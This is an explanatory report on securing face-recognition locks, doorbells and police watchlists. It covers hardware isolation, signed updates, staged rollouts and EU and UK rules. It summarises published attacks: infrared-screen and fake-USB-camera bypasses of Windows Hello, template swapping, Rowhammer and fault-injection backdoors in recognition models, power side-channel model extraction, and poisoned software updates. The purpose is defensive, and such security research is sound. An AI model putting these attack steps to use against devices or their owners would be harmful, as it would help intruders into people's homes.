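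Later methods pack several templates into one encrypted block and compare them at once. *Blind-Match* (2024), by Choi, Kim and colleagues, reports searching 6,144 templates in 0.74 seconds and ranking the right person first 99.63% of the time on the LFW photographs. That is fast enough for an apartment entrance, but ranking the right person first is easier than rejecting strangers at a strict threshold.

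*HERS* (Engelsma, Jain and Boddeti, 2020) handles much longer lists by compressing the templates before encrypting them. It searched 100 million templates in 500 seconds, or five microseconds each. At that rate, the earlier street camera's 500 million daily comparisons would take about 42 minutes of computing, compared with 58 days at the 2018 rate. The faster rate depends on packing a very long list efficiently, so a watchlist of 10,000 might not achieve it.

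Encrypted matching helps only if the key is kept off the server that holds the templates. It also doesn't stop an intruder from adding a false entry, since the system will encrypt a burglar's template just as it does a resident's. If the service returns exact scores, an attacker can learn from them, as Paik and Hwang did when they made master faces for Amazon's service. A service reveals much less if it returns only yes or no and limits the number of queries.

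Neither method would have helped much with the 2019 breaches, because both databases contained photographs. Operators keep photographs so that they can change the model without enrolling everyone again. An apartment manager who deletes them removes the easiest thing to steal, but will have to repeat the 125 hours of enrolment when the model changes.

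## What protection does the device itself need?

Encrypting a template helps only if the device can keep the key from an intruder who controls its software. Protecting the key is harder on a lock than on a server, because an attacker can buy the same lock, or unscrew one from a door, and take it apart at home. The device also has to protect its model and the command that moves the bolt. The best public evidence on how to do this comes from phones and laptops, because Apple and Microsoft publish their designs and researchers have attacked Microsoft's for years.

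### From power-on to an open door

A protected device starts by running the boot ROM, a small program built into the chip at the factory. Nobody can change this program later, so engineers use it as the "root of trust" for everything else. In a process called secure boot, the boot ROM checks the digital signature on the next piece of software before running it, that software checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system.

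In a well-designed device, the camera and the processor share a secret key, and the processor sends the camera a new random number at the start of each session. The camera uses the key and the number to compute a code for every frame. A device without the key can't produce valid codes, and a recording from an earlier session fails the check because its codes were computed with a different number.

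The frames then go to a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that keeps code and data apart from the main operating system. Face detection, liveness checks and recognition should all run there, since Le Roux and colleagues showed that tampering with any one of them can be enough to compromise the system. The templates and the model's weights can stay in ordinary storage if the device encrypts them with a key that never leaves the trusted environment. The device should also check the model's signature whenever it loads the weights.

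A server may want proof that a distant lock is in this state. In attestation, the server sends a random number $r$ and the lock answers with

$$a=\mathrm{Sign}_k\big(r,\;H(\text{software}),\;H(\text{model})\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of a file changes, and $k$ is a secret key in the chip. The server compares the fingerprints with those of the versions it trusts. In federated learning, this would let the server reject a program that impersonates a lock.

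The last step is to move the bolt. Its motor controller should be on the inside of the door and accept only commands that carry a fresh code from the protected part. In the locks that Adler described, the output that releases the bolt is in the sensor unit, so they don't have this protection.

| Protection | An attack it stops | An attack that still works |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Replacing the software on the storage chip | Exploiting a flaw in the genuine software while it runs |
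| Authenticated camera link | Plugging in a device that sends recorded video | Showing the real camera a convincing mask |
| Matching in a trusted execution environment | Malware in the main system that raises a score | A patch that misleads the recognition model |
| Encrypted templates | Copying or swapping templates in storage | Enrolling an intruder through the normal menu |
| Encrypted and signed model | Editing the weights in storage | Changing the weights in memory after the check |
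| Attestation | A lock with altered software that poses as a normal one | A backdoor in the version that the server trusts |
| Authenticated lock command | Connecting two wires behind the panel | Entry by a former resident whose template nobody deleted |

### What infrared and depth add

An infrared camera with its own lamp works in the dark. It is also harder to fool with a replayed video, because ordinary screens emit almost no light at the wavelength the camera uses. Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for signing in to a PC with a face, relies on this by default.

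In *Red Bleed*, Hu, Wang and Chang (2025) built a screen that can show infrared video. They replaced the backlight and polarisers of an ordinary display for less than $400, then played recordings of 22 volunteers to Windows Hello cameras from Dell, HP and Lenovo. The recordings unlocked the PC for every volunteer.

Few attackers have infrared video of their victim, so the team also trained a neural network to produce it from ordinary video. The generated video unlocked the HP system in 97.73% of attempts when the training material included nine matched pairs of ordinary and infrared pictures of the victim, and in 61.25% with one pair. All the failures in the nine-pair test came from a white American volunteer, and the other training pictures showed mostly Asian faces. The method needs at least one infrared picture of the victim, so photographs from social media would not be enough.

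Microsoft released a patch in April 2025. An optional Windows setting, enhanced anti-spoofing, had already blocked the attack by also checking a colour picture. But the setting slows sign-in and needs good light, which a porch doesn't have at night.

Depth sensing is a stronger defence against screens and photographs because they are flat. A device with two cameras a distance $B$ apart sees each point of the face at slightly different places in its two pictures. If the places differ by $d$ pixels and the lens has a focal length of $f$ pixels, the distance to the point is

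$$z=\frac{fB}{d}$$

With $f=600$ and $B=5$ cm, a nose 50 cm away shifts by 60 pixels and an ear 3 cm further back by 56.6, a difference that is easy to measure. The difference falls to 0.4 pixels at 1.5 metres and to about 0.01 pixels at ten metres, so this kind of depth sensing suits a lock much better than a street camera. Apple's Face ID measures depth by replacing one of the two cameras with a projector that casts a pattern of light onto the face. Hu and colleagues conclude that either arrangement would stop their screen but would add parts and cost. A well-made mask has the depth of a face, so the device still needs a liveness check.

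### False video behind the lens

An attacker who can send data to the processor in place of the camera can use a genuine recording of the resident's living face, with matching infrared and depth data if the system expects them, instead of a mask or a special screen. A liveness model may correctly classify the recording as showing a living person.

In 2021, Omer Tsarfati of the security company CyberArk bypassed Windows Hello with a USB device that imitated a camera and sent infrared frames of the PC's owner. According to The Record's *Windows Hello bypassed using infrared image* (2021), a still image was enough because Windows checked infrared input less strictly than ordinary video. The attacker needed the victim's PC, custom hardware and an infrared image of the victim, according to Microsoft's *KB5005478* (2021).

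Microsoft's fix included a setting that lets administrators restrict external cameras. Tsarfati agreed that this reduced the opportunity for attack, but Biometric Update's *Biometric spoof of Windows Hello not really resolved* reported that the attack was still possible. CyberArk's *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery* (2021) warns that any system that accepts a plug-in USB camera might have the same weakness, although CyberArk tested only Windows Hello. An entrance panel with its camera on a separate cable might also have this weakness.

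Fingerprint readers have had this problem too. At Microsoft's request, the company Blackwing Intelligence attacked the fingerprint sign-in on three popular laptops and bypassed it on all three. TechSpot's *Researchers crack Windows Hello fingerprint authentication* reports that the main flaw in each laptop was in the communication between the reader and the rest of the computer.

### Face ID and Windows Hello

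Face ID sends its sensor data to the Secure Enclave, a separate part of Apple's chips with its own boot ROM. Apple says the Enclave creates the face template, encrypts it, and compares new faces with it. The Enclave also encrypts what it writes to main memory and adds a code that reveals any change. Apple says that on chips since the A14 and M1, a second key protects the data the Enclave shares with the Secure Neural Engine. An attacker who takes over the main operating system should therefore be unable to read a template or forge a match.

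Windows Hello normally matches faces in a Windows service. After a match, the service authorises the use of a key in the PC's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores keys and signs with them. In *Windows Hello for Business* (2025), the German security company ERNW found that an administrator, or malware with the same rights, can read and change the face templates in the version for companies. Windows encrypts the templates, but everything needed to derive the encryption key is on the same PC.

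In its first demonstration, ERNW swapped the names attached to two people's templates, and each person's face then opened the other's account. The template file contains a hash that should reveal changes, but ERNW calculated a new one. Later, ERNW enrolled a face on one computer, copied the template into a victim's record on another, and signed in as the victim.

The second attack shows how a shared model can help an attacker even if the model makes no mistakes. The planted template worked because the two PCs had compatible models. A burglar could likewise prepare a template on their own lock and plant it in any lock from the same product line whose software they controlled. The attack fails if each lock encrypts its templates with a different key that the main software can't use.

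ERNW explains that encrypting the templates with a key in the TPM would not have solved the problem. Windows has to read the templates before the user has supplied any secret, so an attacker with the same rights can read them the same way. A PIN is different because the user supplies the secret. A lock that uses face recognition can't rely on the face being secret, so it has to isolate the software that reads the templates.

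Two other researchers, Dirk-jan Mollema and Ceri Coburn, showed in 2024 that an administrator could bypass the face check. They decrypted the data that releases a user's sign-in certificate and used the certificate directly. On a door, the equivalent would be sending the unlock command without running the recognition model.

ERNW reported the template flaw to Microsoft but didn't expect a fix, because similar problems had gone unresolved and Windows already offered Enhanced Sign-in Security (ESS), an option that reduces the risk. The attack requires administrator access. That makes it less worrying on a laptop, where an administrator can already do a lot of damage, than on an entrance panel, where the administrator may be a building manager whose password works on every panel. Germany's federal information security office published the full 170-page analysis in July 2026, according to ERNW's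 *Windows Hello for Business Full Report Has Been Released* (2026).

Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security* describes a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath Windows, that reserves memory Windows itself can't read. The camera writes its frames directly into this memory, where isolated software matches the face. This software also holds the keys to the face templates and has a secure channel to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM).

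| | Face ID | Windows Hello without ESS | Windows Hello with ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where matching runs | Secure Enclave | Ordinary Windows service | Memory isolated from Windows |
| What can decrypt the templates | The Secure Enclave | Any software with administrator rights | The isolated software |
| Camera | Built in, measures depth | Infrared, built in or external | Infrared, built in only |

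ESS and enhanced anti-spoofing have similar names but do different jobs. ESS protects the path from the camera inwards, so it should stop Tsarfati's false camera and ERNW's planted template. ESS alone would presumably not stop Hu and colleagues' infrared screen, because it would pass the camera's picture of the screen to the matching software intact.

### What is inside a doorbell or a lock

Makers of doorbells, locks and cheap cameras publish much less about their hardware. Apple is an exception. HomeView matches faces in an isolated part of the device. Apple lists the Apple TV and HomePod among the devices with a Secure Enclave, and both analyse video from compatible cameras. The analysis itself may not run in the Enclave, though, and other companies make the cameras.

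A typical cheap camera is a small Linux computer with one main chip, some memory and a storage chip. The main chip may support secure boot and isolation, but the manufacturer has to turn these features on and manage the keys. The ZKTeco terminal that Kaspersky examined ran every service with full privileges, which left little isolation between them.

Smaller devices may have only a microcontroller, a simple processor with very little memory. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) run small image recognition networks on the ARM Cortex-M4, a microcontroller they describe as common in such products. More expensive cameras have a graphics processor for neural networks. A buyer can't tell from the processor's name alone whether the model and templates are safe.

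There seems to be no public survey of how many face recognition locks or doorbells use secure boot, encrypt their model or authenticate their camera. A building manager could ask a supplier whether the panel starts unsigned software, whether templates from one panel work on another, and whether the bolt opens if somebody joins the wires outside. An independent laboratory could check the answers on a sample, which would be better evidence than a brochure's claim of "bank-grade encryption".

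### Debug ports and power measurements

Factories test devices through debug ports, a few metal contacts on the circuit board that give direct access to the processor or its startup messages. If the manufacturer leaves them open, someone with a screwdriver and a cheap adapter may be able to copy the storage or load their own software. The attack affects one device, but the copy may contain the model that every other device runs, or a key that works on all of them. Manufacturers should disable the ports before sale and give each device its own keys.

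Even if the port is closed and the weights are encrypted, an attacker can still measure the processor's power use while the model runs. This is a side channel, an unintended source of information about a calculation. Attackers have used it for decades to extract encryption keys. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) simulated the same attack on trained neural networks, giving the attacker perfect measurements. The table shows how many power recordings the attacker needed to make a copy that performed about as well as the original.

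| Target | Layers | Recordings needed without noise |
|---|---|---|
| AES, a standard encryption method | 1 | Fewer than 10 |
| Simple image network | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

Rounding is one reason that a model's weights are harder to recover from power use than encryption keys are. In the 16-bit format that the team studied, the next number after 8 is 8.0078. If a running total stands at 8, adding either 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so the power use can't show which the model added. The attack also needs variation in the data to tell one possible weight from another, and a neural network gradually discards variation, whereas encryption scrambles data more at every step.

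With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million recordings. At one recording per second, that is about 116 days. Face models often have more layers than ResNet-18 (Hu and colleagues used one with about 100), so this is an unlikely way to copy a lock's model today. Qaiss and colleagues note that an attacker may not need the exact weights, since an approximate copy can be good enough for designing adversarial examples. The attacker might also find the same licensed model in a competitor's unprotected lock.

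### Memory faults that alter the model

A device can load a correctly signed model and still run a different one if something changes the weights in memory. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge and refresh it many times a second. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that charge leaks from the neighbouring rows, and some bits there flip before the next refresh.

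One bit can matter a great deal. Many devices store a weight as an eight-bit whole number $q$, which they multiply by a fixed scale:

$$q=-128\,b_7+\sum_{i=0}^{6}2^i b_i$$

A model weight of 5 can be stored as the bits 00000101. Flipping the first bit changes the weight to −123. An attacker who flips the right bits in memory can plant a backdoor without changing the model file, so a signature check on the file will still pass.

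Only a small share of memory cells are vulnerable, and their positions differ even between identical chips from the same manufacturer. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped the weak cells of a particular chip, then designed a backdoor to use the flips that chip could produce. On three memory chips, the trigger worked close to 90% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed above 83%.

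*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, November 2026) extended the attack to computers whose main processor and graphics processor share memory. The attack program paused the recognition software twice, once to move chosen weights onto weak cells and once to flip the bits. The graphics processor then ran the damaged model. Across six combinations of network and number format on one Intel PC, the backdoor worked 88.9% of the time on average, with 86.3% accuracy on ordinary pictures.

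Both teams attacked general image classifiers, so it is unclear how well a face model would keep working after such damage. They also assumed that the attacker knew the model and could already run a program on the same machine. On a badly protected lock, anyone with that much access can send the unlock command directly. The attack makes more sense on a shared server, which Roy and colleagues consider the most relevant target because the same model serves many requests there.

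To attack a fleet of locks, the attacker would have to map each lock's memory separately. This adds to $m$, the work per device in the earlier cost formula, so a shared model helps the attacker less here than in most attacks. Memory that detects changes, like the Secure Enclave's, should stop the attack. A cheaper device could recheck the weights in memory from time to time, though this would slow it down somewhat and use some battery.

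An attacker can also cause physical faults in the device without running a program on it. Hommes and colleagues used electromagnetic pulses and brief disturbances in the power supply to change the calculations of a Cortex-M4 processor. These faults triggered a backdoor they had already planted in the network. Defences that check the picture for a trigger missed the attack because the picture contained nothing unusual. The tests used handwritten digits and small pictures of objects, not faces. At a door, the attacker would have to get a coil close to the chip or reach its power supply, which is a good reason to put the chip on the inside of the door.

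### Price, batteries and repairs

Protected hardware has been slow to spread even in laptops, which cost far more than doorbells. Thurrott's *Need to Know* reports that only some premium models had Microsoft's Enhanced Sign-in Security (ESS), because its parts cost extra. Microsoft has since turned ESS on by default in all Copilot+ PCs, its PCs designed for AI, although some of them lack a suitable built-in sensor. Makers of cheap cameras have even less money to spend on parts that customers can't see.

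Battery locks also have to save power. Suppose recognising a face uses 3 watts for two seconds, or 6 joules, and four AA batteries hold about 40,000 joules. With 20 arrivals a day, and ignoring the motor and standby power, the batteries last about 11 months. An extra second of security checks per arrival cuts this to just over seven months. If passers-by wake the camera 200 times a day, the batteries last only about a month even without the extra checks. A simple motion sensor that wakes the camera less often could save more energy than the security checks use.

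If the processor accepts only one particular camera, a technician can't fit a spare without the manufacturer's help. A replacement lock also can't read templates that the old one encrypted with its own key, so a family would have to enrol again, although an apartment building can send its central list to a new panel. Windows Enhanced Sign-in Security (ESS) has the same drawbacks on a small scale, since it blocks external cameras and deletes existing enrolments when a user upgrades to it. When one of the device's own security checks fails, the lock should refuse to open for a face, but people inside must still be able to get out, and residents need a key or code that works without the failed part.

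### A signed model can still be a bad one

These protections keep the device in the state that its manufacturer approved. If Zehavi and colleagues' weight surgery had made the model treat two people as the same person before the manufacturer signed it, secure boot would accept the file, the trusted execution environment would run it without interference, and attestation would report no problem. The hardware would even keep owners and researchers from inspecting the weights for the backdoor. The protections would also preserve unintentional weaknesses, such as a model's vulnerability to master faces.

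Manufacturers could let independent testers examine the model before signing it, although the detection methods described earlier miss some backdoors. Attestation is more useful after someone finds a bad model, because the operator can then use the model's fingerprint to list every door running it and switch those doors to keys or codes until a replacement arrives.

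## What protection do the update channel, the cloud and the city's control room need?

An attacker who takes over a manufacturer's update system can corrupt a million locks overnight, as fast as the manufacturer could send them a fix for a flawed face model. Secure boot will accept the attacker's update if it carries the manufacturer's signature.

In November 2026, an attacker used a stolen key to put fake updates for cPGuard, a security program for web servers, in the storage of its maker, OPSSHIELD, according to *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026). In little more than 70 minutes, about 2,950 servers installed a fake update and ran it with full privileges. It copied password hashes and secret keys and left a hidden way to run commands. OPSSHIELD then sent out a clean update that removed the hidden access but could not undo the theft. The company's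 *cPGuard security advisory* (2026) says it detected the attack within 12 hours, which is far too slow when a fake update spreads in 70 minutes.

Small built-in computers have the same problem. *Android Car Systems Infected With Malware Through Software Updates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Kaspersky found malware spreading through software updates for the Android computers behind car dashboard screens. A face lock has much in common with a dashboard computer, although none of the door and camera breaches described earlier involved a fake update.

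### Who can sign an update

Some update systems don't check signatures. SC Media's *Linux Threat Hunting* describes how attackers diverted internet traffic meant for Softaculous, a maker of server software. Its customers' servers could accept altered packages because Softaculous's software didn't verify them cryptographically.

A signature check prevents this, but if one key signs everything, whoever steals that key controls the fleet. The Update Framework (TUF), a public design for secure updates, therefore divides signing among four roles with separate keys. Uptane adapts TUF for cars, and locks could use it in much the same way. The last column gives Uptane's example of how many signatures each role should require.

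| Role | What it signs | Signatures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that devices should trust for every role | 5 of 8 |
| Targets | The hashes of the genuine update files | 3 of 4 |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets list | 1 of 2 |
| Timestamp | A frequent statement of which snapshot is the newest | 1 of 2 |

A lock using TUF downloads the timestamp first, then the snapshot, the targets list and finally the update file. At each step it checks the signatures and rejects anything that has expired or is older than the version it already has. It installs the file only if its hash matches the one on the targets list.

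These checks stop two attacks that need no stolen key. In a rollback attack, an attacker sends the lock an old, validly signed model with a known weakness. In a freeze attack, an attacker blocks the newest update so that the lock never receives the fix. The lock detects a freeze when the last timestamp expires, so it needs a clock that an attacker can't set back.

The root keys matter most, because they determine which other keys count. Suppose thieves have an independent 1% chance per year of stealing each of the eight. The chance that they get at least five is

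$$\sum_{i=5}^{8}\binom{8}{i}\,0.01^{i}\,0.99^{8-i}\approx 5.5\times 10^{-9}$$

or about 1 in 180 million, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. This works only if the company really keeps the keys apart. An intruder on the office network can steal five keys stored there as easily as one. Uptane recommends offline storage, such as a USB stick in a safe deposit box, and suggests giving each key to a different administrator.

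Keys that sign new files every day must be kept online, where they are easier to steal. Uptane, an update system for vehicles, limits the harm from such a theft by using two servers. The Image repository holds all the genuine software, and its most important keys are kept offline. The Director is online and selects the software each vehicle should install. A thief with the Director's keys can choose among genuine files but can't make new ones, and a counter attached to each file prevents the thief from choosing an outdated one. However, Uptane lets very simple units check only the Director's signature, and those units would install whatever the thief sent. Makers of cheap locks may want to use the same shortcut, but they would lose the main benefit of having two servers.

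### Recovering from a stolen key

If thieves get fewer root keys than the signing threshold, the manufacturer can replace the stolen keys by publishing a new root file, which must be signed with enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones. A lock that has spent three years in a warehouse can then work through the successive root files until it reaches the current keys.

TUF's specification calls safe recovery "nearly impossible" once thieves have enough root keys to reach the threshold, because they may already have installed malware on the devices. Uptane advises carmakers to bring vehicles in for a manual update even after some less serious key thefts. Without trusted hardware, a carmaker can't easily be sure that a compromised unit has accepted a remote repair.

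Owners can't take a lock to a dealership as they would a car, so servicing locks in person means sending a technician to each one. At half an hour per lock, visiting a million locks would take 500,000 hours, or nearly 300 years of full-time work for one person. Most of these visits would be unnecessary if the locks could prove by attestation that they were running the clean version.

A manufacturer may also want to return to an older model because the new one works badly. Rollback protection blocks this unless the manufacturer reissues the old model under a higher version number. An attacker with stolen keys could publish a file with the highest version number the software allows, so that no later update counts as newer. To allow recovery, TUF requires devices to discard their stored version records when the manufacturer replaces the stolen keys.

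The lock should also keep the old templates, which work only with the old model, until the new one has proved itself.

### What a signature on a model proves

A face model may pass through several companies before it reaches a door, and each needs to know that nobody has altered the file on the way. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a standard format for signing models, and NVIDIA's and Google's model libraries use it, according to OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025). But customers still have to check the signatures by hand when they download a model, as *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes, and some probably don't.

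*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry coalition CoSAI, distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim confirms that the file is unchanged, a provenance claim records the process and data used to produce it, and a property claim might give a test score. The signature shows who made the claim, but the buyer has to decide whether to believe the signer.

A signature shows where a model came from but does not show whether it behaves well. Provenance records help most after someone discovers poisoned training photographs, because a lock maker can then look up every product whose model was trained on them. CoSAI recommends signing a model when training ends and again when it is published, because an insider could alter it in between.

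A supplier's signature also stops being useful if a lock maker stores the model's weights in fewer bits to fit it onto a small chip, because the converted file no longer matches the signature. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of language models converted in this way. None recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it exactly under the study's rules. After the researchers supplied two missing settings for four of the collections, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit.

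The remedy is therefore mostly better record-keeping, and the same probably holds for face models, although Liu and Tsai didn't test any. If a lock maker shared its conversion settings, the supplier could repeat the conversion and compare the files. This would reveal tampering during conversion, but not a backdoor in the supplier's original model.

Occasional inspection of an update server can miss an attack. From April to July 2026, attackers repeatedly tampered with the update servers of AOMEI, which makes backup software, for only five to ten minutes at a time, according to Google Cloud's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026). Most inspections would have found the genuine files back in place. A security company warned AOMEI in June, but the attackers attacked at least twice more, as Martin and Greig (2026) report in *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked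 its software updates*.

A public log makes short attacks harder to hide. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a log that records each signing of a model and lets anyone check a signature against it. If locks refused any model that wasn't in such a log, an attacker couldn't infect even one lock without leaving a lasting record.

### Stopping a bad model at 1%

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than eight million computers. The update was available for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) concluded that the company should release such updates in stages.

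A lock maker could send a new model to 1% of its locks for three days, then to 10% for a week, and then to the rest. With a million locks, a bad model that the maker stops at the first stage reaches

$$1{,}000{,}000\times 0.01=10{,}000$$

locks, and one that it stops at the second stage reaches 100,000. The first group should include old cameras, dark porches and apartment panels, but never all the entrances of one building. CISA, FBI and ACSC's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), guidance from American and Australian agencies, also recommends trying updates inside the company first and having an emergency stop.

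On this schedule, however, 990,000 locks would wait at least three days for a repair. Attackers can study a repair to find the flaw it fixes, as CISA, the FBI and the ACSC warn, and then attack the locks that are still waiting. A fix for a flaw that intruders are already using should probably go to every lock within hours, while a slightly more accurate face model can wait weeks.

Staged release also fails if the attacker controls the schedule, because someone who could forge updates and choose who gets them would send them to everyone at once. With Uptane's two servers, a thief who had only the Director's keys could speed up a release but would have no malicious update to send. An employee who put a bad model into the normal release process would still have to wait for each stage.

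### What the first 10,000 locks would reveal

Suppose the new model wrongly rejects residents 3% of the time, compared with 2% for the old one. At 20 arrivals per lock per day, the first 10,000 locks handle 200,000 arrivals a day, so wrong rejections rise from 4,000 to 6,000. The manufacturer can see the difference within a day if the locks report their totals. It would also learn quickly about crashes and flat batteries.

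False matches are much harder to notice, because the log records them as ordinary arrivals and nobody complains. A model that accepts faces too easily might look like an improvement, because it would reject fewer residents. The manufacturer therefore has to measure false matches before release, using pictures of many people.

A dormant backdoor would pass the first stage because nobody would show those locks the trigger. Even if an attacker used it immediately at ten random doors, the chance that at least one was in the first 1% would be

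$$1-0.99^{10}\approx 9.6\%$$

and a patient attacker would wait until every lock had the model.

CrowdStrike's fault lay dormant in a similar way, although nobody had planted it. One part of the software expected 21 input values, but another supplied only 20. Tests and several earlier releases did not expose the fault because they used a setting that never needed the 21st value. The first update that needed it crashed the computers.

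### Keys, accounts and networks

Each lock should have its own secret key, and the server should store only the matching public key. A thief who takes one lock apart can then impersonate only that lock, and a thief who copies the server's database can't impersonate any. Uptane also allows the server and the device to share a key, which is faster, but a break-in at the key server could then force the manufacturer to replace the keys in every device.

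For every request, a cloud service has to check who is asking and whether that person may use the particular door or camera. Meari's message server skipped the second check. Staff accounts need even tighter limits, because one account may give access to every customer's devices. The Verkada support account would have been much less useful to the intruders if it had opened only one customer's cameras at a time, for an hour, and with that customer's consent.

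The service can also limit how fast any account can act. With a cap of 20 remote unlocks an hour, a thief with a stolen account could open at most 480 doors in a day, and an alert when the account reaches the cap should lead someone to investigate well before then.

Cameras and entrance panels should be on a separate network where they can reach the recognition server but not each other or the office computers. They still need passwords and encryption within that network in case an intruder gets in, as may have happened in Tehran.

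Monitoring can catch some attacks that the model misses. An operator could look for a resident who enters two distant buildings within a minute, or for a visitor who nearly matches dozens of residents in a row, which might be someone trying out master faces. Very frequent entries could reveal that an insider has sold copies of a FIBA patch. If residents come home twice a day on average, at random times, the chance that a given resident enters ten or more times in a day is about 1 in 21,500. With 1,500 residents, an alarm set at ten entries would go off by chance about once every two weeks. False alarms would be more frequent in practice, because residents sometimes go in and out many times a day to walk a dog or host a party. The alarm would also miss an intruder who enters only once.

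### Requiring more than a face

A second factor, such as a key fob, protects a door even when the face model fails. If the panel reads a fob first, it compares the visitor only with that fob's owner. At the 1,500-resident entrance, with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, this cuts a stranger's chance of a false match from 14% to 0.01%, even if the stranger has stolen a fob. The ten master faces would almost certainly match somebody in the building, but would match a particular resident only about 0.2% of the time.

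Even if a backdoor made the model accept everyone, an intruder would still need a fob, so the entrance would be as secure as one that uses only fobs.

Four-digit codes are much safer if the panel accepts only the code of the resident whose face it has just matched. An intruder with three guesses then has a 0.03% chance of entering the right code. If the panel accepts any resident's code, 1,500 random codes cover about 14% of the possibilities, and the intruder's chance rises to 36%.

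A second factor doesn't stop an insider who gives an accomplice both a patch and a code. It also makes the system somewhat less convenient, although a phone can serve as the second factor while it stays in its owner's pocket. Apple's HomeView reportedly works this way.

Designers can also limit what a face match does on its own. It might open the lobby during the day but not a flat, and it should never be enough to enrol another face, create a code or switch off an alarm. A false match would then let an intruder into the lobby for a few minutes but give them no permanent access.

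Residents also need a way in when the internet, the power or the model fails. A mechanical key works without any of these, and a code stored in the lock works without the internet. Attackers may disable the camera to reach this fallback, so a weak lock cylinder or unlimited guesses at the code would undo much of the other protection.

### Who may change a watchlist

Even a perfect face model would act on a false watchlist entry, so the control room needs rules about who can add a face. One officer could propose an entry with a reason, a case number and an expiry date, and an officer from another unit could approve it. The technicians who maintain the system should not be able to propose or approve entries.

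A tamper-evident log makes it hard to change the list secretly. The system combines each new record $e_i$ with the hash of everything before it:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},\,e_i)$$

If someone later deletes or edits record 40, hash 40 and every later hash will no longer match. An administrator with full control could recalculate the whole chain, so the system should send the latest hash to an outside body every day. That body can then detect a rewritten history without seeing any names. Police forces that delete their watchlists after each operation, as the Met does, could keep such a log for longer, provided it identifies people only by case number.

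The log can't show whether the reason for an entry was true, so an inspector has to check some entries against the original case files. A random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one false entry if 5% of entries are false, but only a 0.5% chance if the log has 10,000 entries and only one is false.

Checking every alert is a better defence against a single planted entry, because the entry has no effect until it produces an alert. Someone outside the van could compare the two faces without seeing the score, then look up the warrant in the original records instead of relying on the watchlist. Checking the 2,077 alerts from the Met's live cameras in 2024–25 would have taken about 346 hours at ten minutes each, or less than an hour a day.

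A suspect could walk away during a ten-minute check, so officers may need to approach the person before it is complete. As with a lock, they can limit what a match does by itself. Until the check confirms both who the person is and why the police want them, a match could justify asking for their name but not arresting them. Shaun Thompson, the youth worker whom the Met's system wrongly matched, might then have had a short conversation instead of being threatened with arrest.

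A street system also has to cope with outages. A van that loses contact with the control room can keep using its current watchlist, but it may flag someone the police have since removed. The watchlist should therefore expire automatically. If there is reason to distrust the model itself, the control room must be able to switch off every camera that runs it, and officers need enough practice working without those cameras.

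### At the door or in a data centre?

If each device matches faces locally, an attacker has to break into many devices to steal many templates. Suppose each of a million locks has a 0.5% chance per year of a break-in that exposes one household, while a central service has a 0.1% chance per year of a breach that exposes all of them. Local matching would then expose an average of 5,000 households a year, and the central service 1,000. But the central service would, on average, expose no households in 999 years out of 1,000 and all million in the remaining year. These percentages are invented, and with real ones either design could expose fewer households on average.

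A central service is easier to repair than a million separate locks, because its operator has to replace only one model. If 5% of those locks never installed an update, 50,000 would keep the old flaw. A central service can also limit the number of guesses, compare activity across doors and give an inspector one place to look. However, whoever runs it may be able to search for one person at every customer's door, which is much harder when the templates are spread over a million locks.

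For a house, local matching looks like the better choice. A family needs to recognise only a few people, so it gains little from a data centre, and local matching keeps its templates out of a large database. A manufacturer that moves matching into its locks still has a central target, though, because attackers can go after the keys that sign its updates. It has to protect those keys at least as well as it would have protected a database of faces.

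The entrances to an apartment block need a shared list of residents, but the entrance panels can match faces themselves. The building's server can stay disconnected from the internet except when it has to send or receive data over it, and no other building needs access to the server.

Police need central control over who is on a watchlist, because otherwise each van's crew could build its own list without supervision. A van can match faces on board against a short, signed list, report only the alerts, and delete the list at the end of the operation, so police don't need to send every passer-by's face to a central server.

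## What do laws and certificates require of makers and cities?

A lock maker could adopt most of the protections described so far, but the law requires few of them yet. The European Union has passed the strictest rules, and most of those don't apply until December 2027 or later.

| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| British connected-product law | Makers, importers and sellers of consumer devices | 29 April 2024 |
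| EU AI Act, limits on live police identification | Police forces in the EU | 2 February 2025 |
| EU radio equipment rules on cybersecurity | Makers of wireless devices that use the internet | 1 August 2025 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Makers of connected products sold in the EU | 11 September 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | The same makers, plus importers and distributors | 11 December 2027 |
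| EU AI Act, high-risk rules for remote face identification | Suppliers and users of new systems | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Suppliers and users of new systems | 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, older high-risk systems for public authorities | Suppliers and users | 2 August 2030 |

### Rules that already apply to devices

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act bans default passwords that are easy to guess or the same on every device. Makers must also publish a contact for people who find security flaws and state how long they will supply security updates, though the law sets no minimum period. The law covers consumer products, so it does not apply to an entrance panel that a company sells only to landlords.

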